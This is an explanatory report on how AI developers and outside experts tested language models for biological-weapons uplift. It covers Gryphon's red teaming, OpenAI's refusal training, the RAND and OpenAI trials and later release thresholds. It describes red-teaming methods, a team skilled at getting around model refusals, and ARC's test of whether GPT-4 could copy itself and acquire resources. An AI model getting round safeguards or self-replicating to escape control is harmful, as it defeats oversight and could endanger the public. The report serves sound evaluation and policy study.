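Ten attempts are enough to show that a model sometimes answers correctly, but they give only a rough idea of how often. If a model is right three times out of ten, its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent. Two versions of a model could therefore differ a lot and still get similar scores over ten attempts.

Gryphon used far more attempts to compare models over time. Working with the developers, it tested versions that simulated the performance of models from several months or a year before the study. Casagrande describes the experiment as "more than a dozen questions asked 10,000 times". The margin of error on each question would be at most one percentage point if each was asked 10,000 times, or three or four points if the questions shared the 10,000 attempts, with about 800 or fewer for each. Either margin would be small enough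 to detect a substantial difference.

The experts can hardly have read all those answers. At a minute each, 10,000 answers would take 167 hours, more than the 150 hours Anthropic gives as the minimum for the whole project. If there were 10,000 answers to each of 12 questions, reading them would take 2,000 hours. A program probably marked most of the answers. Anthropic says it developed quantitative evaluations during the project and that an important aim of such work is to turn experts' knowledge into automated tests.

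If a program marked the answers, some of the apparent improvement could have come from better writing instead of better knowledge. A program may accept a wrong answer because it contains the expected terms, and newer models tend to write more fluently and use more of those terms. A spot check by Gryphon's virologists would have caught this, but Casagrande does not describe how the answers were marked.

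He reports that the earlier versions were significantly less able to answer the questions, and he expected the next generation, perhaps arriving within a year, to make fewer mistakes. He thought the study came at an unusual time. Gryphon, he thought, would probably have judged the risk low a year earlier because the models did not understand scientific concepts, while models that could truly help with misuse might already be available a year later.

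Casagrande does not explain how a current model can simulate an old one. The stand-ins may have been smaller models, which would fit Anthropic's finding about size, or copies that the developers had saved partway through training. Related models differ from each other in fewer ways, so a change in the results is easier to interpret. But the result depends on the assumption that a smaller or less trained model behaves like one from a year ago, so it is good evidence that the models were improving but weaker evidence of how fast.

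### What the experts found

Anthropic reported that current models could sometimes produce "sophisticated, accurate, useful, and detailed" knowledge at an expert level. They did so infrequently in most of the areas it studied but frequently in others, which it did not name. Casagrande gives a more alarming account, writing that the models gave useful, accurate and detailed information at every step of the path to a weapon.

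Repeated questioning may account for much of the difference. A model that gives an expert-level answer one time in five does so infrequently, as Anthropic puts it, but ten attempts will usually produce at least one. Casagrande was also writing later, after his firm had worked with several developers, and he usually refers to "frontier LLMs" in general, so some of what he describes may come from models other than Claude.

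OpenAI said GPT-4's information was most likely to be useful to people without scientific training. Gryphon thought experienced scientists could benefit too, because making a weapon involves subjects that no ordinary scientific career covers, and even a skilled microbiologist is a novice in them. For people with less training, the models could help with earlier choices, obtaining materials and problems in the laboratory.

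The most specific finding came from a member of the Gryphon team who had been a postdoctoral fellow in a laboratory that studied a virus capable of causing a pandemic. The models, this person found, could troubleshoot common difficulties in working with that virus at the level of a postdoctoral researcher. GPT-4's testers had found its instructions for long tasks vague or wrong. The two results are compatible because explaining why one step failed is easier than planning every step correctly in advance.

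Anthropic concluded that a model without safeguards could speed up an attacker who otherwise had only the internet, and could make some otherwise impossible tasks possible. It called both effects "likely small today" but growing relatively fast. This was a judgement, since a comparison with a search engine was still among the experiments Anthropic wanted to run. It also expected that connecting models to other software would make them more capable in biology, as it had in chemistry when Andrew White tested GPT-4.

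Casagrande told the Senate forum that he was "surprised and dismayed" by how capable the models already were. He was reacting to what the models knew, while Anthropic's calmer-sounding "likely small" was an estimate of how much that knowledge would change what an attacker could do.

### The warning for the next two to three years

Amodei had presented the main findings to senators the day before Anthropic published its post. He said that some steps in making a biological weapon require knowledge that people cannot find on Google or in textbooks, and that current models could fill in some of these steps, but "incompletely and unreliably". He warned that extending the trend by two to three years suggested a substantial risk that AI systems would be able to fill in all the missing pieces. Anthropic's post also gave a period of two to three years, "rather than five or more".

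The warning became less careful as people repeated it. In his written testimony, Amodei made it conditional on a lack of appropriate safeguards, but he left out this condition when he spoke, according to the transcript in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024). Before he spoke, the subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, who had read the written statements, told the hearing that some witnesses expected the most severe biological dangers in two years, and that they might come sooner.

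Counting from July 2023, the period ran from July 2025 to July 2026. According to Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4, by May 2025 the company could no longer rule out that its newest model helped enough with such weapons to require stricter safeguards.

Amodei based his forecast on the growth of the resources that go into AI. He estimated that the number of chips used to train a model was rising two- to fivefold each year, that chip speed was doubling every one to two years, and that algorithmic efficiency was doubling every year. He proposed multiplying these figures, which gives roughly 6- to 20-fold growth a year. Over the two to three years his warning covered, that would be at least 32-fold in two years and as much as 8,000-fold in three. This range is too wide to support a precise date. It also doesn't show how quickly models will stop making mistakes about biology,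 so the forecast also depended on evidence that better models did better on the experts' questions. The comparison with older versions provided some of that evidence, but it used simulated models and its scores were not published.

Amodei told the hearing that the scarcity of expert knowledge helped protect people from attack, so a model that supplied the knowledge would remove a protection. Some biosecurity researchers objected to this part of the argument. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley of George Mason University, who has interviewed former American and Soviet bioweapons scientists, told Semafor that much of the necessary knowledge is tacit. She argued that people acquire it by working in a laboratory and that a model could not reproduce it. She also thought that forecasters tend to imagine technology developing in a straight line and to ignore the difficulties its users face.

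Gryphon could not answer this objection with its rubric, which tested only what a model could put into words. Its troubleshooting result suggests, though, that the boundary between written and hands-on knowledge is less firm than Ben Ouagrham-Gormley implied. Researchers usually learn how to rescue a failing experiment at the bench, from experience or from a colleague, but a chatbot was able to give at least some of that advice in writing. However, the person who judged the advice already had the experience. Gryphon's test involved only questions and answers, and it would take a laboratory test to find out whether someone without that experience could follow the advice and succeed.

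## Did either exercise measure uplift, and what were the findings used for?

Neither exercise measured uplift. Each had some of the parts of a test that could have done so, but they lacked different things.

| Requirement | OpenAI's weapons testing of GPT-4 | Gryphon's testing for Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Partly: search engines, with no published design | No |
| Control group | None reported | No |
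| Participants like the feared attacker | No: specialists | No: specialists |
| Scored outcome | Partly: research time and accuracy, with no published scoring method | Partly: accuracy of the model's answers, with no task for a person to complete |
| Safeguards off | Mostly | Partly |
| Reported numbers | No | No scores, only the size of the test |

OpenAI's testers compared GPT-4 with a search engine, which is the right kind of baseline, but the company published too little for outsiders to repeat the comparison.

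Gryphon's rubric scored the accuracy of a model's answers without a baseline, so it did not account for how easily someone could have found the same information with a search engine or in a library. Casagrande, who had told the Senate forum that the study alone could not establish whether the models provided uplift, called the lack of a large enough comparison "a major shortcoming of our work so far". He added that such a comparison would also identify which kinds of information help an attacker most, so developers would know what to control.

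Anthropic judged that a model without safeguards could help an attacker work faster than with the internet alone, but left the comparison with a search engine for future work. The judgement therefore depended on the experts' sense of what people can find online.

OpenAI could have included a control condition without recruiting more testers. For each question, testers could have tossed a coin to decide whether to research it with GPT-4 or with a search engine, never researching the same question twice. OpenAI does not describe doing anything like this.

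Both companies used specialists as testers, although the attackers they worried about ranged from untrained people to scientists working outside their field. Gryphon's staff were a poor substitute even for those scientists, because biosecurity specialists spend their careers on the subjects a weapon involves.

Both exercises are rated "partly" on scoring because the teams judged answers or research, which are only steps towards what an attacker wants to do. Gryphon had the better measuring tool, a fixed list of questions that it could put to any model. OpenAI's testers recorded time saved at equal accuracy, which is closer to a benefit for the user.

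OpenAI came closer to testing without safeguards, since GPT-4-early had few of them. Anthropic switched off its monitoring but left the model's trained refusals in place.

Neither company published results that a reader could use to calculate an effect.

Combining the two methods would have been a clear improvement. Someone could have tried to answer Gryphon's questions with a search engine, and the same virologists could have marked those answers alongside the model's. That would have measured how much better the model was than a search engine as a source of information, though it would not have shown whether a person could do more with the information.

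### How OpenAI turned the findings into refusals

OpenAI used the experts' work largely to train GPT-4 on what to refuse. For example, it collected extra training data to make the model better at refusing requests for help with dangerous chemicals. In one published example, GPT-4-early complies with an expert's request of this kind, while GPT-4-launch apologises and declines.

OpenAI printed this pair in the system card's section on harmful content, in the same figure as requests for an antisemitic post and for help with money laundering. For that section it chose content that could do harm regardless of context, though it acknowledged that context plays a key role in whether content is harmful. Uplift depends almost entirely on context, because the same paragraph may be useless to a chemist and valuable to someone who has never studied the subject. When OpenAI used the expert's finding as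 an example of forbidden content, it no longer addressed who would benefit from the answer.

The refusal training relied on what OpenAI calls a rule-based reward model. GPT-4 received a reply from the model in training, a rubric written by people, and sometimes the prompt. It then sorted the reply into a category, such as a refusal in the style OpenAI wanted, an evasive refusal, a reply with disallowed content, or a safe answer. The training rewarded refusals of prompts that OpenAI knew were harmful and answers to prompts it knew were safe, so the model became more likely to give such replies over many repetitions.

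Most of the prompts came from OpenAI's users, with their consent. OpenAI added others that were written by its red teamers, generated by models, or taken from existing datasets. The red teamers' prompts were probably most useful for subjects like weapons, since few ordinary users would ask a specialist's questions. OpenAI also had its models rewrite forbidden requests into acceptable ones that were as similar as possible, and checked that GPT-4 did not refuse them. Much legitimate chemistry and biology is close to something dangerous, so without this step the model might have learned to refuse whole subjects.

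Gryphon's rubric was a list of questions for testing a model's knowledge, while OpenAI's was a set of rules for classifying replies. The sample options that OpenAI printed cover whether a refusal gives reasons and whether a reply contains harmful content, but not whether that content is correct, so a working recipe and a useless one would fall into the same category. That is acceptable for teaching refusals, since a company would want the model to refuse both requests. However, the training could succeed completely without anyone learning how dangerous the original answers were.

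The experts also influenced which automatic tests OpenAI chose. However, the numerical safety tests OpenAI built followed the categories of its content policy. Their best-known result was that GPT-4 responded to disallowed requests 82 per cent less often than GPT-3.5.

The 82 per cent reduction is relative, so the number of forbidden answers that remain depends on how often GPT-3.5 gave them. If GPT-3.5 had complied with 40 out of 100 prompts, about 7 would remain, and if it had complied with 10, about 2 would remain. The prompts were also chosen to be difficult, so the result is a poor estimate of how often ordinary use produces a forbidden answer.

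OpenAI published two other results alongside the 82 per cent figure. GPT-4 followed company policy on sensitive requests, such as those for medical advice, 29 per cent more often than GPT-3.5. On a public set of text fragments that tend to provoke abusive language, it produced toxic text 0.73 per cent of the time, compared with 6.48 per cent for GPT-3.5. OpenAI gave no separate figure for weapons requests, so readers can't tell whether refusals of them improved by more or less than 82 per cent, or how many the test contained.

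The refusals also did not remove the underlying knowledge, so the released GPT-4 presumably still contained what the experts had found in GPT-4-early. OpenAI describes filtering erotic text out of GPT-4's training data, but it does not describe doing the same for weapons information. It acknowledged that some users could get around the refusals. The company also trained classifiers to detect new kinds of misuse, and it could warn, suspend or ban users who repeatedly broke its rules. These measures must have reduced what most people could get from GPT-4. It is unknown how much they reduced the uplift available to a determined attacker, because OpenAI had not measured the uplift before adding them.

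### Anthropic's filters and the "2x" score

Anthropic also changed its model's training after the biology project, and reported that these straightforward changes meaningfully reduced harmful outputs by helping the model distinguish harmful from harmless uses of biology. It linked this to its work on Constitutional AI, a method in which a model judges and revises answers according to a written list of principles.

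Anthropic also added classifier-based filters to make it harder for an attacker to get the many connected, expert-level pieces of information that a weapon requires. These filters followed directly from the threat models that Anthropic and the experts had written at the start, which identified the danger as accurate answers that build on one another. They serve a different purpose from a rule that blocks any reply mentioning a forbidden subject. The experts' account of how an attack would work therefore shaped the product more visibly at Anthropic than at OpenAI.

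Anthropic did not publish a figure for how well the filters worked, only the word "meaningfully", and it did not report how often they blocked legitimate biologists. It also did not publish the rubric results for the model with its new protections, which would have been the most direct check, since Gryphon already had the questions.

The number Anthropic did publish, Claude 2's "2x better" score for harmless responses, came from a different test. Anthropic ran Claude 2 and Claude 1.3 on a large set of harmful prompts and scored the replies automatically, with regular checks by hand.

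"2x better" most naturally means that Claude 2 gave half as many harmful responses as Claude 1.3. It could also mean twice as many harmless ones, but only if Claude 1.3 had responded harmlessly to no more than half the prompts. By the first measure, OpenAI's 82 per cent reduction is between a fivefold and a sixfold improvement. The two figures do not show that OpenAI made more progress, though, because the companies used different prompts and started from different models.

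The score would also have been a poor guide to the biology work, even if the set included weapons questions. If, for example, 10 of 1,000 prompts were about biological weapons, a model that answered all ten would score only one percentage point differently from a model that refused all ten, and an improvement in handling insults could easily hide that difference. Anthropic described the set as representative but did not publish how many prompts covered each subject.

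### Could any result have stopped a release?

When they published their findings, neither company said what level of danger would have led it to withhold a model. OpenAI described the release of GPT-4 as a balance between minimising risk, enabling beneficial uses and learning from deployment. It did not say how much time the model would have had to save users, or how complete its weapons instructions would have had to be, to stop the release.

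Another dangerous capability evaluation in the system card suggests that such tests were not a formal condition of release. OpenAI gave early versions of GPT-4 to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, to test whether the model could copy itself and acquire resources without human help. ARC found those versions ineffective at this. It had not tested the final version, which was better in some relevant ways, and OpenAI wrote that ARC would need to test that version before anyone could judge it reliably. OpenAI released the model without this further test. It may have had good grounds for thinking the risk was low, but a company with a fixed requirement would normally complete the test first.

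Anthropic came closer to defining a threshold, because its threat models covered how accurate and frequent dangerous answers would have to be. But it did not publish those figures or publicly link them to a release decision.

Either company may have had a private limit. Nathan Labenz asked OpenAI's staff about theirs and got no answer. By December 2023, Casagrande was describing a more formal role for this work. Gryphon was building evaluations for several developers, aiming to keep unsafe models from reaching the public. OpenAI later published ratings of this kind, including a scorecard for GPT-4o under its Preparedness Framework, its system for rating dangerous capabilities.

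### The criticism that nobody had tested a baseline

Other people soon used the companies' findings to support stronger claims than the tests justified. *Propaganda or Science*, an essay on the forum LessWrong by the pseudonymous blogger 1a3orn (2023), gave the most detailed criticism. It checked every citation on biological risk in a policy paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI. That paper argued that some future models would be too dangerous to release as open source, which would let anyone download, alter and run them. A number of AI researchers shared the essay on social media, according to Semafor, which had also asked Anthropic about its experiments. The company declined to say more.

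1a3orn proposed two tests for evidence of danger. Under the principle of substitution, a model adds to the danger only if people cannot easily get the same information elsewhere. Under the blocker principle, lack of that information must be a serious obstacle to making the weapon. If 99.9 per cent of the difficulty lies in equipment and laboratory work, a perfect source of information removes only the remaining 0.1 per cent.

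1a3orn argued that the GPT-4 system card failed the first test. The policy paper had cited the card as evidence that models could reduce the expertise an attacker needs, because GPT-4 had re-engineered known harmful compounds. According to the card, those compounds were publicly available online, which 1a3orn took as evidence, if anything, that GPT-4 posed no threat beyond that of the internet. 1a3orn was also unimpressed by the chemistry test in which GPT-4 found and ordered a compound, since anyone able to connect the model to the specialist software probably did not need the model.

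The criticism of the citation is fair, but the conclusion about GPT-4 goes too far. A modified version of a public compound is not necessarily public, and 1a3orn's quotation omits OpenAI's statement that some of the compounds could harm whole populations. 1a3orn's discussion of the card also omits the search-engine comparison, the only result in the card that directly addressed substitution. That comparison was weak evidence against 1a3orn's conclusion, because it suggested that GPT-4 did offer an advantage, at least in time.

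1a3orn considered Anthropic's findings the best evidence the policy paper had, but still not enough. Nobody outside the company could see the data or learn what "small" meant. In its post, Anthropic did not say whether the experts had also spent 150 hours looking for the same information online, or whether the model would still have sped up an attacker who had textbooks and journal subscriptions as well as the internet. 1a3orn compared basing policy on such statements to taking the word of someone who "seemed pretty smart".

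The policy paper also overstated Anthropic's findings. It said that red teaming of Claude 2 had identified significant potential for biosecurity risk, but Anthropic had not named the model, and its more serious warning was about systems two or three years away. In the replies to *Propaganda or Science*, one reader who otherwise thought the essay somewhat exaggerated agreed that the citation was misleading, because the more serious warning was about future systems.

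1a3orn's most useful point was about research that can produce only one answer. Several of the policy paper's other citations led back to an experiment in which students without scientific training questioned chatbots about causing a pandemic. Because no comparison group used only a search engine, the experiment could not have shown that chatbots made no difference. 1a3orn exempted Anthropic's unseen data from this criticism. OpenAI's search comparison should be exempt too, since the testers could have found that GPT-4 saved no time.

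### Why an early warning need not wait for a trial

Many who replied to *Propaganda or Science* accepted that the evidence did not show that existing models helped bioterrorists, but they disagreed about what followed from this. One wrote that it still made sense to evaluate what models know about biology before they become useful to an attacker. Others pointed out that the policy paper concerned future models and explicitly did not claim that existing ones were already too risky.

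1a3orn conceded that the essay should have paid more attention to this distinction, but replied that the policy paper moved between the two, making factual claims about models that might be far in the future and recommending things to do soon.

1a3orn criticised a similar experiment that a researcher at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, had helped write. The researcher agreed that a search-engine control would have made it much more rigorous, and that the experiment did not show that current open-source models significantly increased the risk. The researcher's main defence was that people use models as inexpensive expert tutors, and that anyone who expects them to be useless for weapons should also expect them to have almost no effect on ordinary biology over the next 3 to 10 years, which few people would bet on. This is a persuasive argument that models increase the risk, but it does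 not establish by how much, because a weapon may depend more on equipment and practice than most research does.

In *Propaganda or Science*, the blogger 1a3orn argued that a tutor who explains biotechnology in general might be nearly as useful to an attacker as one willing to discuss weapons. If so, the companies would remove only a small part of a model's uplift by teaching it to refuse weapons questions, even if it refused far more of them. An uplift trial could test this by giving one group a model that refuses and another group the same model without refusals.

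The dispute is harder to resolve because some of the evidence is secret. Another SecureBio employee argued that biosecurity researchers base their views partly on evidence they consider too dangerous to publish, but acknowledged that they could still be misreading it. 1a3orn responded that anyone who wants laws based on secret evidence must meet an unusually high standard, for instance by paying trusted critics to examine it. Anthropic briefed governments and other AI developers on the details of its findings, so some outsiders could question them, though not necessarily people inclined to disagree.

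The best argument for acting early is that an uplift trial may come long after a model's release. OpenAI published its trial ten months after releasing GPT-4, so a company that waits for such a trial before adding any protection may leave its public model without it for most of a year. Casagrande wanted developers to build in safety before models could truly help an attacker. For a company's own chatbot, that precaution has fairly small downsides. If the filters turn out to be unnecessary, they will mainly have blocked some questions from legitimate scientists, and the company can remove them.

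Developers cannot recall an open-source model once people have downloaded it, which strengthens the case for caution before release. But a ban would deprive researchers and businesses of the model's benefits, which 1a3orn thought could outweigh a modest increase in risk. The expert findings of 2023 were good enough to justify filters and further testing, but they were much weaker support for a ban, which requires some estimate of how much danger the model adds.

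The lack of evidence remained a problem after the first trials. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) concluded that the available studies did not support popular concerns about AI and biological risk. It recommended analysing the whole chain of steps from developing a harmful substance to using it, a more formal version of 1a3orn's blocker principle. Even a well-designed comparison with a search engine would cover only the parts of that chain where lack of information is the obstacle.

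## How did controlled uplift trials follow from this testing?

Soon after its tests for Anthropic, Gryphon Scientific helped with two controlled trials that tested whether language models help people plan biological attacks. RAND ran one in the summer and autumn of 2023, with Gryphon's staff among its participants and judges. Gryphon also wrote tasks for the other, which OpenAI published in January 2024. Casagrande told the Senate forum that red teaming had left open whether a model gives an attacker an advantage over other tools, and that RAND ran its trial to test this.

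### What passed from the expert tests to the trials

Casagrande co-wrote the report on OpenAI's trial, and its acknowledgements include Sarah Shoker, who had led the proliferation testing of GPT-4. Gryphon also kept the structure of its earlier questions. Its list for Anthropic had followed the whole technical path to a biological weapon, and its five tasks for OpenAI covered the path from the first idea to release. Neither company has published its set, so it is unclear whether Gryphon reused any questions. In the trial, people answered the questions with or without a model, whereas Gryphon had put the earlier ones to the model alone.

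OpenAI presents the earlier red teaming as its starting point, citing the GPT-4 system card and Anthropic's 2023 findings as evidence that models can give people information relevant to biological threats. It points out that this evidence does not show whether models make the information more accessible than the internet already does. RAND's trial was the only existing evidence it could cite on that question.

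### RAND's trial

Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024), in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, asked teams of three to plan an attack on paper while playing a doomsday cult, a terrorist group or a private military company. The 12 main teams were split across four scenarios. In each, one team had only the internet, one also had a chatbot that RAND calls LLM A, and one had a different chatbot, LLM B. RAND assigned the teams at random and did not name the models, which dated from summer 2023.

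The teams had seven weeks, and each member could work up to 80 hours. A team of three could therefore spend up to 240 hours on its plan, compared with the minimum of 150 hours that Anthropic reports for its whole project with Gryphon. RAND suggested that each team include a strategist, someone with biology experience and someone with language model experience. Including three extra teams, 45 people took part, 27 from RAND and 18 from Gryphon.

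Eight judges, two of them from Gryphon, marked the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). Four marked the biology and four the operational side, such as how the attackers would carry out the plan. RAND combined the two marks into a viability score:

*viability = √(biological score × operational score)*

This formula penalises a plan that is strong on one side and weak on the other, which makes sense because an attack fails if either side fails. A plan with marks of 5 and 1 gets 2.2, while a plan with two marks of 3 gets 3.

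| Average score | Internet only (4 teams) | With a model (8 teams) | Difference | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | 4.13 | 3.38 | −0.75 | 0.37 |
| Operational | 3.06 | 3.38 | +0.31 | 0.41 |
| Viability | 3.52 | 3.30 | −0.22 | 0.64 |

The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the models had no effect, and researchers usually call a result significant when it is below 0.05. None of these differences was close to significant. No plan received a score that RAND considered satisfactory, whether or not it was written with a model's help.

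The trial could have missed a useful amount of help. RAND estimated that the trial could detect only changes in viability of about one point or more, which is over a quarter of the internet-only teams' average score.

The models' refusals also limited what the trial could measure. LLM A refused so many detailed questions that its users went back to the internet, and one of its teams told RAND that the model "just saves time". LLM B answered more freely, but its teams had to check its answers, and one thought it might have slowed them down. RAND tested only models with safeguards, so its result reflects the help teams could get from those models, which may be much less than the models could provide without safeguards.

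The extra teams showed how much a plan's score depended on who wrote it. Two of them had operational experience but little knowledge of biology or language models, and their plans ranked last and third from last among all 15. A third team, skilled at getting around refusals, produced the highest-scoring plan, but according to its chat logs it hardly used that skill and succeeded mainly by reading scientific papers carefully. Its score may be too high, because only four judges marked the plan and it was not included in the group discussion that had lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average.

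### Why Casagrande's early account differs from RAND's result

In December 2023, the month before RAND published its report, Casagrande told the Senate forum that teams with a model had planned the operational side of an attack "significantly better" than teams without one. He said there was no significant difference on the scientific side, and he called the finding preliminary because there were so few teams. In that report, the operational advantage is 0.31 points with a p-value of 0.41, so it could easily be chance.

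Neither account explains the change. Casagrande may have been thinking of LLM A, whose teams did better than the internet-only teams on operations in three scenarios and equalled them in the fourth. Their average advantage was 0.88 points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.14). He may also have seen scores the judges gave before they met to discuss the plans, or he may have used "significantly" in its everyday sense. A senator who read only his statement would have thought that a trial had already found uplift in operational planning.

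RAND's publicity, by contrast, was too reassuring. Walsh (2024) reports in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that RAND announced that language models did not add to the danger of biological attacks by non-state groups. He points out that the trial had tested only whether people could write a plan. Mouton and colleagues were more careful in the report itself, writing that their results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk".

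### OpenAI's trial

OpenAI's trial was larger than RAND's and much shorter. It included 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university course in biology. Half of each group, chosen at random, had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. Everyone worked alone for up to five hours on the five tasks. The experts with GPT-4 used the version that did not refuse, while the students used the standard one.

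A Gryphon virologist marked the answers without knowing who had used the model, and a second expert checked the marks. On a ten-point scale, GPT-4 raised average accuracy by 0.88 points for the experts and 0.25 for the students. It raised completeness, meaning how much of the necessary detail an answer contained, by 0.82 points for the experts and 0.41 for the students. OpenAI warned that the gains in completeness might be partly due to models writing long answers, while people using the internet do not always write down everything they find. The model had no clear effect on how original the answers were or how difficult people found the tasks.

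The trial also found no evidence that the model saved time, whereas the GPT-4 system card had reported savings of several hours. The results don't strictly contradict each other, since tasks in the trial took only about 20 to 30 minutes, too short for the model to save hours. But the time saving was the system card's best evidence of uplift, and the first proper comparison that OpenAI published did not find it.

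The trial's scores can't establish that GPT-4 helps experts more than beginners, because the two groups used different versions of the model. Refusals may not explain much of the gap between the groups, since a simple text search found them in only about 10 per cent of the students' conversations. But the version without refusals also differed in other ways, such as giving longer lists and more figures. The students were also more experienced than OpenAI had intended, with a median age of 25.

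OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy and that the effect was too small to be conclusive.

### The dispute over the statistics

The conclusion depended on a statistical correction. When many differences are tested at once, one is likely to look significant by luck, so OpenAI used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests. OpenAI does not give the number it used, but five measures, five tasks and two groups of people make 50 possible tests, which would lower the threshold to 0.001. None of the differences was significant after the correction. In a footnote, OpenAI acknowledged that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had tested only that.

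Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, argued that OpenAI should have done that. He wrote that the correction is for researchers who search through many results without a clear hypothesis, whereas this trial had an obvious main question, which was whether the model makes people more accurate. He thought OpenAI had probably made an honest mistake that led it to underreport a risk.

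Marcus also noted that experts with GPT-4 did better on all five tasks, and compared this to getting five tails in five coin tosses, which has a 1 in 32 chance. The comparison overstates the evidence because the same people did all five tasks. If chance had put slightly better biologists in the GPT-4 group, that group would tend to lead on every task. He also pointed to one task on which 4 of the 25 experts with GPT-4 scored at least 8, OpenAI's threshold for concern, compared with 1 of 25 without it. If GPT-4 had no effect, at least four of those five people would still be in the GPT-4 group about 17 per cent of the time.

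Marcus is right about the main question, because correcting for 50 comparisons makes it very hard for a trial with 25 people in each arm to detect anything but an enormous effect. But OpenAI does not report choosing total accuracy as its main measure in advance, and researchers can easily pick the most striking measure once they have the results. Marcus proposed a larger trial of experts with one preregistered test. Until such a trial was run, the fair reading was that GPT-4 without refusals probably helped experts a little to find and write down accurate information.

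OpenAI thought the lack of refusals might help explain why its conclusion differed from RAND's. It also mentioned its larger sample, different marking and shorter tasks.

### How uplift became a condition for release

Both companies had written uplift into their rules for releasing models before either trial appeared. Anthropic (2023) put its Responsible Scaling Policy into effect on 19 September 2023, eight weeks after its post on the biology project. The policy sorts models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modelled on the levels laboratories use for handling dangerous organisms. An ASL-2 model may give information about weapons, but either a search engine could supply the same information or the model is too unreliable to be useful in practice. Access to an ASL-3 model would substantially increase the risk of a catastrophe, such as thousands of deaths, compared with access to only search engines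 and textbooks.

Anthropic drew on its expert red teaming to classify Claude 2 as ASL-2. It estimated that Claude 2 and similar models could repeat dangerous information available elsewhere, and could sometimes, but not reliably, give information that was hard to find any other way. Anthropic was also developing biological tests for ASL-3, which it described as "a more systematized version" of that red teaming. The policy required a judgement against a baseline, which the red teaming had not included.

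The policy let Anthropic lower a model's level if the baseline moved because dangerous information had become easier to find. But Anthropic could not count information available from other companies' chatbots, because each developer could then excuse its own model by pointing to a rival's. Anthropic also committed to delaying a release, or pausing the training of larger models, if its safeguards fell behind a model's abilities. It expected these limits to matter "in the next year or two".

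OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) followed on 18 December. Its ratings for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats depend on who gains from the model:

| Rating | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Low | Gives information about as useful as textbooks and search engines |
| Medium | Gives existing experts meaningfully better help in creating a known threat |
| High | Gives such help to anyone with basic training in the field, or enables an expert to develop a new kind of threat |
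| Critical | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, helps anyone at all create a known one, or does the full technical work without people |

OpenAI would release only models that scored medium or below with safeguards in place. Help for experts in making a known weapon counted as medium, so even a clear result for experts in the January 2024 trial would not by itself have stopped a release. The students' result mattered more for release, but it was smaller than the experts' and came from a model that still refused some questions.

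Neither company specified how much help would be too much. OpenAI gave doubled speed as an example of medium risk in cyberattacks, but for weapons it wrote only "meaningfully improved". It called its thresholds speculative, and in the trial it said it did not yet know what size of effect would be dangerous. Neither policy made a randomised trial the only way to decide, so experts still had to judge what a measured effect meant for the decision.

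### The decisions of 2025

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model with ASL-3 safeguards. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) then in force still committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. According to Claude Opus 4's system card, people who used the model to plan how to acquire a biological weapon scored 63 per cent on average, compared with 25 per cent for people with only the internet. Published lists of uplift results give this as a ratio of 2.53.

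This was a much larger effect than either earlier trial had found. But the three trials used different tasks and marking schemes, so the figures don't show how fast models improved. A score of 63 per cent doesn't mean that 63 per cent of the plans would have worked. Because scores can't exceed 100 per cent, a control group score of 25 per cent limits the ratio to four. After the trial, Anthropic decided that it could no longer rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached ASL-3, and it applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution.

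OpenAI made a similar decision two months later, in July 2025. It treated ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that could browse the web and carry out tasks, as "High" in biology, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. By then, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allowed the company to release such a model once safeguards had sufficiently reduced the risk.

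Both companies thus acted before a trial had established that a model would help someone make a weapon. This is sensible when the measurement is uncertain and the possible harm is so large, but it means that a "High" rating or ASL-3 safeguards do not prove uplift.

The commitments have since changed. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since April, centres on a safety roadmap and published risk reports, and covers the AI Safety Levels only in notes in an appendix. When Anthropic introduced this approach in February 2026, Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause development over inadequate safeguards if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

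### Was the 2023 warning right?

Amodei had warned that within two to three years, a period that ended in July 2026, AI systems might be able to fill in all the missing pieces of making a biological weapon.

Amodei's warning was about right on when the companies would start treating the danger as real. Anthropic introduced its stricter safeguards 22 months after he spoke, and OpenAI rated ChatGPT agent "High" two years after. Anthropic was also right in September 2023 to expect that its limits would matter within a year or two. Casagrande had suggested that models able to truly help with misuse might be available as early as 2024, before either company made its decision.

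Evidence of what models know also supports the warning. The New York Times' *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026) describes a study in which ChatGPT did better than 94 per cent of expert virologists on difficult questions about laboratory procedures. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) went further, concluding from examples of models' answers that existing models could already guide motivated users in developing biological weapons. RAND published the paper just over a year after its own trial had found no significant help with planning. Unlike the trial, the examples do not show what people would have managed without the models' guidance.

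The best evidence against the warning is a laboratory trial that Hong and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 novices to work with language models or with the internet alone on tasks resembling those needed to make a virus. Only 5.2 per cent of the people with models completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent of those without, and the difference was not significant. If a model could fill in all the missing pieces for a beginner, many more of the people with models should have finished. The result also supports Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's argument that much of the necessary knowledge comes from working in a laboratory.

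However, very few people finished in either group. The percentages are consistent with 4 of 77 people finishing with models and 5 of 76 without, a difference of about one person. A rough 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 9 percentage points worse with a model to 6 points better, so models could have nearly doubled the success rate without the trial detecting it. The trial does show that models didn't make the work easy for novices.

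The New York Times, apparently referring to this trial, adds that chatbots can help novices learn some laboratory skills. Novices may still be unable to complete the full sequence, since they have to succeed at every step. The participants were also all novices using models from mid-2025, the beginning of Amodei's period. The trial therefore doesn't show what a trained biologist could do, or what anyone could do with the more capable models released later in that period.

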